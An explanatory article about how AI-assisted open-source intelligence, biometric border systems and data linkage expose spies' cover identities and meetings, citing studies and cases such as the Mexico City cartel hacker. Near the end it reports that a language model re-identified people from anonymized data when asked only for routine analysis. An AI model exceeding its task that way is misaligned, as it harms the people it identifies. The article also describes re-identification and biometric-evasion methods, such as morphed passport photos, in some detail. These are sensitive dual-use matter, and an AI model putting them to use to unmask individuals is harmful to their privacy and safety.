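# How AI-enabled open-source intelligence is changing human espionage and state secrecy

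## Human spies, open sources and surveillance data

Human espionage is the collection of secrets through people who have access to them. Intelligence services call the product human intelligence, or HUMINT, and distinguish it from intercepted messages, satellite photographs and open-source intelligence (OSINT), which analysts produce from information anyone may lawfully obtain. For most of the twentieth century, spies and open-source analysts had little to do with each other's work. Cameras, phones, payment cards and websites now record much of what people do. Many of those records have leaked or gone on sale, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made them searchable. As a result, an analyst at a desk can sometimes find out who a spy is, where the spy has been and whom the spy met.

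### Recruiting and meeting a source

A case officer is an intelligence service employee who recruits and handles sources, the people who pass on secrets. (The CIA's own literature calls a source an "agent", a word that in writing about AI means a kind of software.) *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists six stages in the relationship between officer and source. The first is spotting, when the officer looks for people who could supply information that analysts or policymakers want. The officer then assesses whether a person's job or connections really give access to that information, and what might move the person to spy. During development, the officer builds a relationship and tries out small requests. At the recruitment stage, the officer asks the person outright to spy. Handling follows, often for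 years, with training, meetings, new tasks and debriefings. In the last stage, the officer passes the source to a colleague or breaks off contact.

CIA officers traditionally sum up the reasons for spying as money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego. In a study of Americans caught spying, 47 percent of those active in the three decades after 1947 said they did it for money, as did 74 percent of those exposed in the 1980s. Burkett thinks the list is too crude, and the case of Aldrich Ames supports his view. Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 meaning to sell information once, for $50,000. The KGB's counterintelligence chief there, Victor Cherkashin, paid him and then talked mainly about keeping him safe. Ames wrote out a list of names on the spot and went on spying for nine years.

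Most of the work is duller than that. For every hour on the street, an officer spends many more writing up the last meeting and preparing for the next one. The source has to keep doing the job that provides the access and travel to meetings without drawing attention. Ana Montes, an American defense analyst, spied this way for Cuba for more than 16 years. Throughout that time, any slip can alert the other side's counterintelligence officers, whose job is to find and stop foreign spies.

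Case officers have relied on cover and tradecraft to prevent this. Cover is a false account of who an officer is and why they are there. An officer under official cover poses as a diplomat or other government employee, and diplomatic status usually means that the worst penalty is expulsion. An officer under non-official cover poses as someone with no tie to the government, such as a business traveler, and attracts less suspicion but has no such protection. Either kind of cover only has to withstand the checks the other side can make. When those checks meant paper files and telephone calls, a modest amount of false paperwork could do much to support it.

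Tradecraft is the set of techniques that hide an officer's movements and messages. Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* (2026) names the classic ones: the meeting in person, the dead drop (leaving material in a hiding place for someone else to collect later) and the brush pass (a handover between two people who seem only to walk past each other). These work only if nobody is watching, so officers learn to know at all times whether they are under surveillance, which The Soufan Center's *Traditional Espionage Challenged by Ubiquity of Emerging Technologies* (2021) calls their "status". Officers could once find out by spotting the people following them, but where cameras and phone networks do the tracking, there may be nobody to spot.

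Espionage of this kind is clandestine, which means the service hides that it is happening. A covert operation, such as an act of sabotage, may be visible to everyone, and the service hides only who is behind it. Officers need cover and tradecraft for both.

### Open, purchased, leaked and hacked data

The CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) gives the official American definition of OSINT as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific need. The *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for American agencies, defines publicly available information as whatever the public can read online, buy or subscribe to, and whatever a casual observer could see or hear. This includes newspapers and satellite photographs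 from companies that sell to anyone. Scholars disagree about what OSINT means, and *The rise of open source intelligence*, an academic review, counts the semantics of the term among the field's four main debates.

Commercially available data are records of a kind that companies customarily sell or license. Phones, cars and household appliances generate them, and data brokers gather and resell them. Most of this trade falls within OSINT because anyone with the money can buy the data, but the ODNI definition also includes data that companies supply only to governments. A panel of outside advisers, whose report ODNI (2022) commissioned, considered only data that the general public can buy and still found a great deal of sensitive information. American police generally need a warrant to get one person's long-term location records from a phone company, yet the same type of information about millions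 of Americans is openly for sale. Foreign intelligence services can buy it too. Sellers often remove the names, but buyers can often restore them by comparing datasets.

Leaked and hacked data become public without their owners' consent. *Ethical conundrums* (2025), a study of how researchers into far-right extremism should treat such material, reserves "hacked" for data taken by breaking into a computer or network. "Leaked" is a looser term that, in ordinary use, often implies that an insider with access passed the material on. The ODNI panel expressly excluded stolen information bought on a black market from commercial data, so paying for either kind does not make it commercial.

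In practice investigators mix all of these. In 2020 Bellingcat, a group of open-source researchers, and its partners identified the Russian security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, presents this as a feat of OSINT but lists leaked telephone records among the materials in the same passage. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the team also bought data on the black market, which journalists treat as an ethical last resort. The American definition of OSINT includes the word "exclusively", so by that definition the result was more than OSINT. Such mixing is now routine. Aleph, an archive that reporters around the world search, holds over 1,100 leaked datasets, and GIJN reports that the people who run it classify 260 of them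 as hacked.

The boundary between open-source and other information is hard to draw once a stolen file is on an open website, because the official test of public availability depends on whether people can access the information, regardless of how it got there. These distinctions matter a good deal to law-abiding agencies, journalists and courts, but they don't protect an undercover officer, because a hostile service will use whatever it can get.

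### Ubiquitous technical surveillance

American agencies call the overall condition ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS). The FBI defines it as the widespread collection and analysis of data for the purpose of "connecting people to things, events, or locations". The definition appears in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), which examined how the bureau protects its own people and operations. The FBI sorts the data into five kinds.

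| Kind of data | What the FBI includes | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual and physical | Identification through cameras or by people watching | A street camera films a diplomat sitting down with an engineer |
| Electronic signals | Traces from mobile phones and other devices | Two phones connect to the same mast on the same evening each month |
| Financial | Transactions linked to an account holder | A card payment places its owner in a particular café |
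| Travel | Hotel stays, border crossings, plane reservations | An airline booking puts two strangers on the same flight |
| Online | Advertising data from web browsing, social media use | An advertising record places a phone inside a ministry's car park |

A single record of this sort is usually innocent, but a few together can identify a spy. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General cites 2015 work by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that four transactions in card records without names were enough to identify the cardholder 90 percent of the time. Combining different kinds of data makes identification easier still, as when a hacker paid by a drug cartel used an FBI official's phone data together with Mexico City's street cameras in 2018.

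The threat predates the term, but according to the auditors, recent commercial technology has put it within reach of less sophisticated states and criminals. Some officials at the FBI and the CIA call it "existential". The public record does not show how much damage it has done to either agency, because the Inspector General redacted much of the detail, including the pages on what the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had learned.

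### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that someone knows and hides, such as the range of a missile or the planned date of an attack, and an intelligence service with the right access can obtain it. A mystery is something nobody has decided yet or nobody can know, such as whether a wavering ruler will go to war in two years or whether a regime will outlive its founder, so there is no answer to steal. CSIS largely regards future developments in public health, migration and the economy as mysteries.

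Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, argues in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that human sources still matter chiefly because some secrets exist only in the minds of dictators and terrorists. A leader's intention is a secret even if he has told nobody, but what he would decide was a mystery until he made up his mind.

Knowing an adversary's secrets does not always reveal what it will do, as Israel learned in 2023. According to CSIS, Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan for the October 7 attack at least a year beforehand, but did not know whether Hamas would carry it out. A unit assigned to challenge prevailing views warned four times that Hamas was preparing for a confrontation, and the leadership still reached the wrong judgment. Surveillance data have the same limit. They record what people have already done, so they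 can help uncover secrets that leave a physical or digital trace but are much less useful for predicting a choice that someone has yet to make.

### What AI adds to existing data

All five kinds of UTS data existed before the current generation of AI, but no staff could watch a city's cameras around the clock or read every message board in forty languages. According to CSIS, information was scarce during the Cold War and worth great risks to obtain, whereas now it is easy to get and the hard part is processing and interpreting it. AI reduces the work this takes.

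Facial recognition is the most familiar case. Software can identify a person by matching their face against a whole database (one-to-many search). CSIS says that a service with one image of a suspected case officer could trace that person's movements around the world over ten years and find everyone seen with them. That would require archived footage from many countries, which few services can have, so it is better read as the outer limit of the technique than as ordinary practice.

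AI can also link records, showing that a phone, a hotel booking and a bank card probably belong to the same person. It can build up what analysts call a pattern of life, meaning where someone usually goes, when, and with whom. Counterintelligence services can use this capability to catch spies, but Ewbank also sees it as useful for the CIA's own recruiting, both to identify potential sources and to study the digital surveillance its officers must move through.

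Translation and transcription let analysts use material that few of them could read or had time to listen to. The CIA uses AI for both, and for a first sorting of what deserves attention. Its OSIRIS platform, which other American agencies share, uses a language model to summarize open-source material and answer questions about it through a chatbot. Ewbank stresses that OSIRIS does not write finished analysis.

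The newest addition is the AI agent, software that uses an AI model to carry out a multi-step task on its own. In a common design, the model works out what it needs, calls a tool such as a search engine or database, and uses the result to choose the next step, repeating this until it has an answer or reaches a stopping point. Each of those tools used to require its own trained specialist. Agents can search for people and also write to them. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American policy group SCSP, argues that AI could develop hundreds of potential sources at once, in separate conversations, and leave the delicate judgments to human officers.

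Little is publicly known about how far intelligence services have adopted these methods. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, states that the most advanced AI is already changing how case officers do their jobs. The campaign group Privacy International tried to find out what agencies are doing. Its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* could establish only that they appear to use AI on vast quantities of public and private data, probably to map relationships and track movement, and that they do so "almost entirely in secret".

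*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, 37 of which dealt directly with its subject. AI systems do well at sorting information. Shafee and colleagues tested seven chatbots on picking out Twitter posts about cybersecurity, and GPT-4 scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means that it found every relevant post and flagged no others. The same chatbots performed about 25 percent worse than older, specialized software at extracting particular names and identifiers from the posts, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know who did something.

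More than twenty of the studies raise the concern that AI systems invent facts, but Palmieri and colleagues found only one, by Allam, that measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system does so. The rate was 4 percent on a private, carefully chosen dataset, and the system failed to finish 11 percent of its tasks. A counterintelligence service could accept such figures if the software only listed people for officers to look into, but they would be much harder to accept in a tool that briefed a head of government.

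Current systems probably make fewer mistakes than these numbers suggest, because most of the studies date from 2023 to 2025 and tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which their makers have since replaced several times. Most of the tests also concerned hackers and malware, and few involved tracing a person.

The other gap that Palmieri and colleagues describe is that researchers have tested their open-source intelligence agents only on material they assumed to be genuine. Better models do not by themselves close this gap. The assumption is unsafe. Ranade and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write false reports about cyber threats, and ten professional threat hunters accepted the fakes about as often as the real ones. Intelligence services routinely plant false information, and nobody has published a test of how an open-source intelligence agent handles it. For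 now, Palmieri and colleagues would have AI collect and sort material and leave verification to human analysts.

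## False identities and biometric databases

A cover identity consists of a name, a life history and a reason to be present. A case officer who arrives in a foreign capital posing as a sales manager for a pump manufacturer, for example, claims that the name in her passport is hers, that she studied and worked where her résumé says she did, and that the city has customers worth visiting. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true, and counterintelligence officers check each one differently.

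They check the name against the passport and, increasingly, against the traveler's face and fingerprints. They check the life history by looking for the traces that a real career leaves online and in other people's files. They still check the reason to be present mostly by asking questions. Cunliffe (2021), in *Hard target espionage in the information era*, describes "secondary screening", in which airport officers take a traveler aside, question them at length, search their bags and compare the answers with databases. A watchlist, an odd itinerary, a paperwork error or chance can trigger it. One CIA officer suspected that dressing too casually for the holder of a diplomatic passport had been the trigger.

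### One-to-one matching and one-to-many search

At an automated passport gate, a camera photographs the traveler and software compares the picture with the one on the passport's chip. This is one-to-one matching. The software turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a template, and reports a match if the similarity between the two templates is above a threshold the operator has set.

An intelligence officer travelling under a false name can easily pass a passport gate, because the gate confirms only that the traveller matches the passport photograph, and the photograph is real. Border officers rely on the government that issued the passport to verify the name, and that government may be the intelligence officer's employer.

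One-to-many search compares one face or fingerprint with a whole database, without using the name. If the pump saleswoman came through the same airport four years ago as a conference interpreter with a different name, the search returns the interpreter's record. The border officers can then see that one person has used two names, even if they do not know her real name or which passport is false. An American intelligence officer whom Cunliffe quotes calls biometric registration "one and done", since the body stays linked to the name on the first passport.

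### The arithmetic of false matches

Searching a large database also turns up people who merely look alike. The false match rate is the probability that the software will take two different people for the same person. The average number of such mistakes in one search is:

expected false matches = database size × false match rate

Searching 10 million records at a false match rate of one in a million returns about 10 false candidates, whether or not the traveler has a real record. Grother (2026) notes in *Face Recognition* that this strict rate is roughly what Apple claims for unlocking a phone by face, but a phone compares each face with only one or two others.

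The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of biometric matching software. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability that a search returns at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of records. In the example, this probability is 99.995 percent, so nearly every innocent traveler would set off an alarm. Limiting false alarms to 3 in every 1,000 searches of a database of 12 million records would require a false match rate of about one in four billion.

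The formula assumes that a search is a long series of one-to-one comparisons, but NIST notes that a significant minority of search programs instead adjust their scores so that false alarms do not multiply as the database grows. False match rates also vary between groups of people. Grother shows that one program, at a single threshold, falsely matched pairs of East European men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs of West African men about once in 1,550. A border database therefore produces more false suspicion for some nationalities than for others. Fingerprints and irises largely avoid this problem.

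Ten false candidates per search become a bigger problem as the operator runs more searches. A counterintelligence officer investigating one suspect can check ten candidates by hand and discard most of them by age, nationality or dates of travel. An airport with 100,000 arrivals a day would get a million candidates a day. For investigations, operators therefore have the software return a fixed number of the closest faces for a person to review. For automatic identification, they set a high threshold and accept whatever passes it.

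Human review is a weak safeguard. People are bad at comparing photographs of strangers, particularly when they are tired, hurried or untrained, and Grother rates software as far superior. Humans may still do better with people they know well and with twins. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes automating part of the review by training software to judge whether the person is in the database at all. Databases often hold several photographs of each person, and the software would use how the top candidate's other photographs rank. If the top candidate is the right one, they should also rank high, and if the resemblance is a coincidence they probably will not.

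### Face and fingerprint search in 2026

According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, NIST compares facial recognition programs at a fixed false alarm rate of 3 in 1,000 searches and counts how often each one misses a person who is in the database. In NIST's February 2026 results, the program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.06 percent of the people it should have found in a database of 12 million (NEC, 2026). At those rates, such a system would miss about six of every 10,000 travelers who had an earlier record under another name, and it would raise about 30 false alarms for every 10,000 travelers who had no earlier record.

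The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranks first in the 12-million-person test and in most of the others. It also said that its errors in the test on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no absolute error rate.

The 12-million-person test uses police mugshots, which are well lit and taken from the front. To see how well the software handled less controlled pictures, Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database of 12 million other people and searched for it using other pictures of himself. Around 2023, leading programs ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when he was wearing sunglasses or had turned his head by 60 degrees. By 2026 they could do the same with a full profile, and with a driver's license photograph taken 17 years after the portrait. A few pictures still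 caused nearly all the programs to fail.

According to Grother, errors still come from very poor images, long gaps between photographs, injuries and children's faces. One program failed to find 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whom a border system had photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier. Accuracy is highest for people between 30 and 60, an age range that covers most of a case officer's career.

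Old photographs also become easier to search as face recognition software improves. Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, while programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them with a false match rate below one in two million. A photograph that was useless to a counterintelligence service when it was filed may therefore identify someone today.

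Fingerprint search is even more accurate. Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results* reports a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, with false alarms in 1 of every 1,000 searches, for the kind of fingerprint scan common at borders. The company Dermalog had zero misses at that false alarm rate in the same class of scans, according to Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark*.

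### Recognition at a distance

Face recognition is much harder with people in the street than with travelers at a passport desk, who stand still and look at the camera, though the gap is closing. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best programs of 2015 and 2024 on the same videos. In footage from an airport concourse, searched against 48,000 people, the miss rate fell from 35 percent to 5 percent. In a public space, searched against 4,800 people, it fell from 26 percent to 1 percent. With long lenses and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 meters through turbulent air, but accuracy dropped significantly at 650 meters and beyond.

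Other features of the body can help when the face is too small or out of sight. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system that combines the face, body shape and gait. It corrects the video for the blur that moving air causes, scores each feature separately, and gives more weight to body shape and gait when the view of the face is poor. The researchers tested it on 424 people filmed outdoors, some from as far away as 1,000 meters and some from drones, and added 675 other people to the database as distractors. In one-to-one matching, FarSight scored 83 percent with the face visible and 65 percent without it, but it did much worse at one-to-many search.

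| What the test measured | Face visible | Face hidden or unusable |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching: share of true matches accepted, while wrongly accepting 1 impostor in 1,000 | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| Search when everyone filmed is in the database: share of people whose record came among the top 20 | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Search when some people are not in the database: share of recorded people missed, with false alarms in 1 search in 100 | 44.9% | 69.3% |

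One-to-one matching helps a surveillance team that already has a suspect and wants to check whether someone seen from a distance is that person. Identifying an unknown person requires the kind of search in the bottom row, where FarSight missed nearly half of the people it should have found, even with their faces visible. Each of those searches covered fewer than 900 people. By the formula above, the same threshold in a database of 12 million would return more than 100 false candidates per search.

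The 83 percent is also an average over many distances and camera angles, so it does not describe performance at 1,000 meters. Progress has been fast. In the same search, the previous version of FarSight missed 79 percent and the new one missed 45 percent. Liu and colleagues report that in a separate NIST test on similar footage, FarSight missed 32 percent and two leading commercial systems missed 53 and 66 percent. These results date from early 2025, and newer systems are probably better.

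### Biometric borders

For a long time, whether a traveler using an alias faced a one-to-many biometric search depended on the country. Russia began requiring fingerprints with visa applications in 2014, and China started a nationwide program to fingerprint arriving foreigners in 2017. By contrast, the CIA judged that European systems posed a "minimal identity threat", according to documents that WikiLeaks released and Cunliffe quotes. European authorities used biometrics mainly for immigration control and policing, and CIA officers rarely fitted the profile they were looking for.

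That judgment predates the EU's Entry/Exit System, which replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals on short stays. According to the Council of the EU's *Entry/exit system* page, the system stores the traveler's passport data, facial image and fingerprints, the date and place of each entry and exit, and any refusal of entry. It started on October 12, 2025, and has operated at every external border crossing of the 29-country Schengen area since April 10, 2026. *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (Wahl, 2026) reports that more than 45 million crossings were recorded before the system was complete.

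The EU's new border system links each crossing to the traveler's biometric data, whereas a passport stamp showed only that a document had crossed. An intelligence officer who entered Portugal under one name and Finland under another would therefore leave both names in the same database. The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks* reports that the system has exposed identity fraud.

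Border guards also still check why a traveler is coming. The Connexion's *EES* reports that they refused entry to 43,728 people between the launch and mid-2026, more than a third of them (16,383) for not sufficiently justifying the trip. The EU also plans to require visitors who need no visa to obtain an authorization, called ETIAS, before they travel. VisasNews reports that its launch was scheduled for the last quarter of 2026.

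Diplomats are the main exception. Cunliffe writes that, by international custom, Russia and China do not collect biometrics when they issue diplomatic visas. Intelligence officers under official cover may therefore have no fingerprint record in either country, unless airport officers fingerprint them during secondary screening.

### Checking a life history

Professionals are now expected to have an online past. When a traveler claims to be a sales manager, an airport officer can look for her on professional networks, on her employer's website and in the photographs of the people she says she studied with. If she has no online trail, or one so thin that it looks manufactured, she will probably fall under suspicion at once. The United States and Russia both ask some visa applicants for their social media history, and the American request goes back five years. The Soufan Center says that a traveler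 who carries no phone, or switches it off at certain hours, also gives a rival service a reason to look closer.

A recently created online history can look as suspicious as no history at all. An intelligence service can write a profile for an undercover officer in an afternoon, but other people create most of the records of a real person's past. Classmates post old photographs, a running club publishes its results, and a trade association leaves a list of conference speakers online for 15 years. The service does not control the dates on these records and may not know where they all are.

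Face search connects this material to a traveler without needing a name. Cunliffe warns that a forgotten graduation photograph on a classmate's blog could expose even the deepest cover. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, reports on a prototype from Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police forces. The tool could follow a face search with automated research into the person's online identity, background and associates, which would combine the checks on name and life history in a single query.

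Counterintelligence services can also use records that nobody meant to publish. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, and taken files on nearly 22 million people. American officials attributed the theft to China. The files included fingerprints and the questionnaires on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past addresses.

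The CIA kept its own personnel records, so the theft did not include them, but their absence could be useful to China. Cunliffe cites the journalist Gordon Corera, who explains that a rival could check the list of American diplomats at an embassy against the stolen files. Genuine State Department employees should be there, so anyone who is missing may be an undercover officer.

This comparison becomes less useful every year, because diplomats who joined after the theft are also missing from the stolen records. The fingerprints stay useful much longer. If someone held an ordinary federal job in 2014, joined the CIA later and arrived in Beijing under a false name, their fingerprints could match a stolen record under their real name. Cunliffe suggests that such people may now be unable to take jobs that depend on cover in China.

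David Aitel, a former National Security Agency employee, has described how a rival could also compare records from the United Airlines hack with the personnel files to identify people who often flew to and from the area around CIA headquarters. American counterintelligence officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that China and Russia were cross-indexing clearance applications, airline records and medical insurance forms. The number of officers they have identified this way is not public.

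### Is alias travel over?

Nigel Inkster, a former deputy head of the British foreign intelligence service MI6, has said that the days when officers could plausibly adopt different identities are "pretty much coming to an end". Biometrics would end alias travel altogether only if an officer's biometric data were already on file under another name, the state checking the alias had access to that file, and the record were good enough to match. Genuine documents would also have to be of no help to the officer.

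An officer visiting a country for the first time may not be in its biometric database. In that case, the officer registers under the alias, and the biometrics then support the false name, because every later visit shows the same person returning with the same passport. Michael Ross, a former officer of the Israeli service Mossad, therefore recommends using one alias per country. But fewer officers now arrive with no biometrics on file. One who studied in China after it began fingerprinting visitors probably left prints there under their true name, years before being recruited. A facial recognition search of the web can also find an officer whose face is online, even if no government has it on file.

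Access to the other file is the weakest part of the argument, because rival states rarely open their border databases to each other. Ross's advice depends on this, but Cunliffe points out that where countries share biometric data, an officer can use only one alias across the whole group, and the groups keep growing. The Entry/Exit System has turned most of Europe into one such group. Intelligence services can also steal or corrupt data that other states won't share. Bellingcat reported that Russia's security service, the FSB, pressured an IT contractor in 2015 to open a back door into the British visa system. The British government denies that the Russian officers who poisoned Sergei Skripal in 2018 got their visas this way.

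Poor records still protect some people. The exemption for diplomats leaves gaps, and a picture taken in childhood or in bad light may not match. Some countries also let passport applicants supply their own photographs, and Grother warns that an applicant can submit a blend of two faces, which lets two people use the same passport. Software detects such blends more reliably when it compares the passport photograph with a live picture than when it inspects the passport photograph alone. These gaps are closing as border guards take new pictures under controlled conditions and better software matches the old ones.

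A government can issue its own officer a real passport, driver's license and tax number in a false name. Examining the documents will not reveal the deception, and one-to-one matching of the officer against the passport will succeed. But issuing genuine documents does not remove an earlier record of the officer from another state's database, and it does not help an officer who poses as a citizen of some other country.

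Biometrics have ended, or will soon end, one person's use of several names in any state that registers every visitor and searches the records. A single alias, built early and kept for years, can still work, especially in a country the officer has never visited. Losing it is a serious setback, because the officer can't replace it there. Some services have concluded that officers are safer living under their true names.

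An intelligence officer may not find out that an alias has failed. A suspicious biometric result or a six-month-old LinkedIn account does not prove spying, and a state that turned away everyone with one would turn away many honest travelers. Cunliffe expects counterintelligence officers to let such a person through the airport and mark them for surveillance. Much of that surveillance could be done by camera. In Dubai in 2010, hotel footage exposed the team that had killed the Hamas commander Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, though only after the killing. An intelligence officer who leaves the airport unquestioned may therefore lead counterintelligence to a source.

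## Finding spies by patterns in data

An officer whose name, face and life history pass inspection still has to meet sources, and meetings leave records. Glenn Chafetz, who led a CIA effort to modernize tradecraft until 2019, described the change to David Ignatius for a July 2025 Washington Post column, republished by the blog Station HYPO. In the old days, Chafetz said, "If you didn't get caught red-handed, you didn't get caught." Today one camera may film an officer on the way to a dead drop, and another may film the source collecting the package a week later. Because both recordings stay on file, nobody has to be watching at the time.

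Investigators can search such files years later, once they have a reason to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA forced to curb spying in Lebanon* (2011), an Italian prosecutor used phone records in 2005 to help identify 26 Americans who, he said, had taken part in abducting a Muslim cleric from a Milan street two years earlier. A judge convicted 23 of them in their absence, including the CIA's former Milan base chief.

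Iran also looked for spies in travel records. After Ali-Reza Asgari, a general in the Revolutionary Guards, disappeared in Turkey in 2007, the government reviewed its citizens' past trips abroad, especially to countries where Iranians need no visa. An unnamed Western intelligence official told the Associated Press in 2011 that the United States, Britain and Israel soon began losing contact with some of their Iranian spies.

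### Record linkage

Record linkage means deciding which records in different files belong to the same person. It usually takes four steps. Software first puts the records into a comparable form, so that a hotel's check-in records and a phone company's connection records use the same clock and the same map. It then limits which records it compares, often to those from the same city and week, because comparing every record in one file of a million with every record in another of the same size would take a trillion comparisons.

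The software next scores each remaining pair, giving rare coincidences more weight than common ones. Sharing a Friday flight from London to New York means little, since hundreds of people took it. Two records that share a guesthouse in a small town on three separate dates probably belong to one person, or to two people who know each other. The software accepts the best match if its score is high and clearly above the second-best, and otherwise gives no answer. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a method of this kind to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public profiles on the film site IMDb.

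### Co-presence analysis

Co-presence analysis looks for people or devices that were in the same place at the same time. One coincidence means almost nothing in a city, so analysts count how often the same people or devices coincide and compare that with what chance would produce.

Suppose an officer meets a source in a city with 5 million phones, and 5,000 of them, one in a thousand, are in the neighborhood that evening. If everyone moved at random, about five of those phones would also be nearby at the officer's next meeting, in another neighborhood. Almost certainly none of the five would be near a third meeting by chance, so any phone near all three would deserve attention. Real people have routines, so the phones of the officer's colleagues and neighbors would also show up near all three, and analysts would have to rule them out by checking where those phones go on other days.

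Leaving the phone at home helps less than one might expect, because location data shared by other people may still reveal something about a person's movements. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* measured how well a person's movements can be predicted from other people's. Acquaintances' movements contained up to 94 percent of the predictive information in the person's own, and those of strangers who often arrived at the same places at similar times contained up to 85 percent. Both figures are upper limits.

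### How few points single a person out

The classic study, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013), analyzed 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each location only to the hour and the nearest antenna, yet four such points were enough to single out 95 percent of the people. By the paper's formula, making the records ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

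Critics replied that a person who stands out among a million people would not stand out in a whole country. One critic, Khaled El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1 percent of people in a dataset of around 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this on three months of records from a million people. El Emam's method predicted that two points would single out 30 percent of them, but the true figure was about 70 percent. Using their own model, Farzanehfar and colleagues estimated that four points would single out 93 percent of 60 million people, though they could prove only that the share was at least 22 percent. With a fifth point, that proven minimum rose to 87 percent.

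*How Tough Is Location Anonymization* (2025) found similar results in a dataset of 100,000 people in Japan. One known place and time singled out 13 percent of them, and two singled out 97 percent.

A trail that is unique to one person still doesn't reveal that person's name. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested whether AI agents could find the name in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and, for ethical reasons, simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. Their software, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked out where each phone was at night and during the working day, searched public sources for people who fitted both addresses, and stopped when the evidence was weak.

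The researchers found that public information was enough to name 25 of the 43 volunteers. The software correctly named 18 of those 25 and misidentified one other person. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. In 2007, a researcher using real tracks from 172 drivers and an online telephone directory had identified about 5 percent of the drivers. The sample of 43 is small, and the software did best with people listed in a public residential register. A security service usually has better registers than the public, so it would probably find the task easier.

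### Identifying people from what they write

Until recently, record linkage needed data in neat columns. Language models can also link pieces of ordinary writing, which could help an intelligence service identify an official who complains about his ministry on an anonymous forum, or find an account an officer used before joining.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and usernames from the users' information, then gave the agent a summary of the rest and let it search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who advertise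 their identity are easier to find than people who hide it, so the success rate would probably be lower for anyone careful.

Another of their experiments resembles someone abandoning an account and opening a new one. They split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and placed the later parts among 10,000 candidates. Their system matched about a third of the pairs, and 99 percent of its answers were correct. A version of the Netflix method matched almost none.

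Whether AI agents identify anonymous people better than older methods do depends on the model. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents two slightly altered film ratings and asked which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users they came from. GPT-5 got 79 percent right and Claude 4.5 got 53 percent, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the hand-built method. In a separate test, Claude 4.5 linked the data to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although the researchers had asked only for routine analysis.

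*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), published in October, is the largest comparison of current models. Wen and Li generated 822 fictional interviews about work, each based on a real person with a public web page, and removed the direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. Two of the five used models with downloadable weights, which an intelligence service can run on its own computers without the developer noticing. Six configurations were right on 89 to 97 percent of the answers they marked as high-confidence.

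Replacing the identifying facts with plausible false ones gave some protection, halving the models' average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

### The cartel hacker in Mexico City

In June 2025 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General disclosed how a criminal group had combined phone and camera data to find people who were talking to the FBI. In 2018, while the bureau was investigating the Sinaloa cartel of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, a person connected to the cartel told an FBI investigator that it had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out some of interest, including an FBI official posted there. The hacker used the official's phone number to get the phone's call records and location, then used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people he or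 she met.

According to the FBI investigator, the cartel used the results to intimidate potential sources and witnesses, and in some cases to kill them. The account rests on a person close to the cartel and on the FBI. The Inspector General did not publish names or the number of deaths. Nothing in the account involves AI, and a person seems to have done all the matching.

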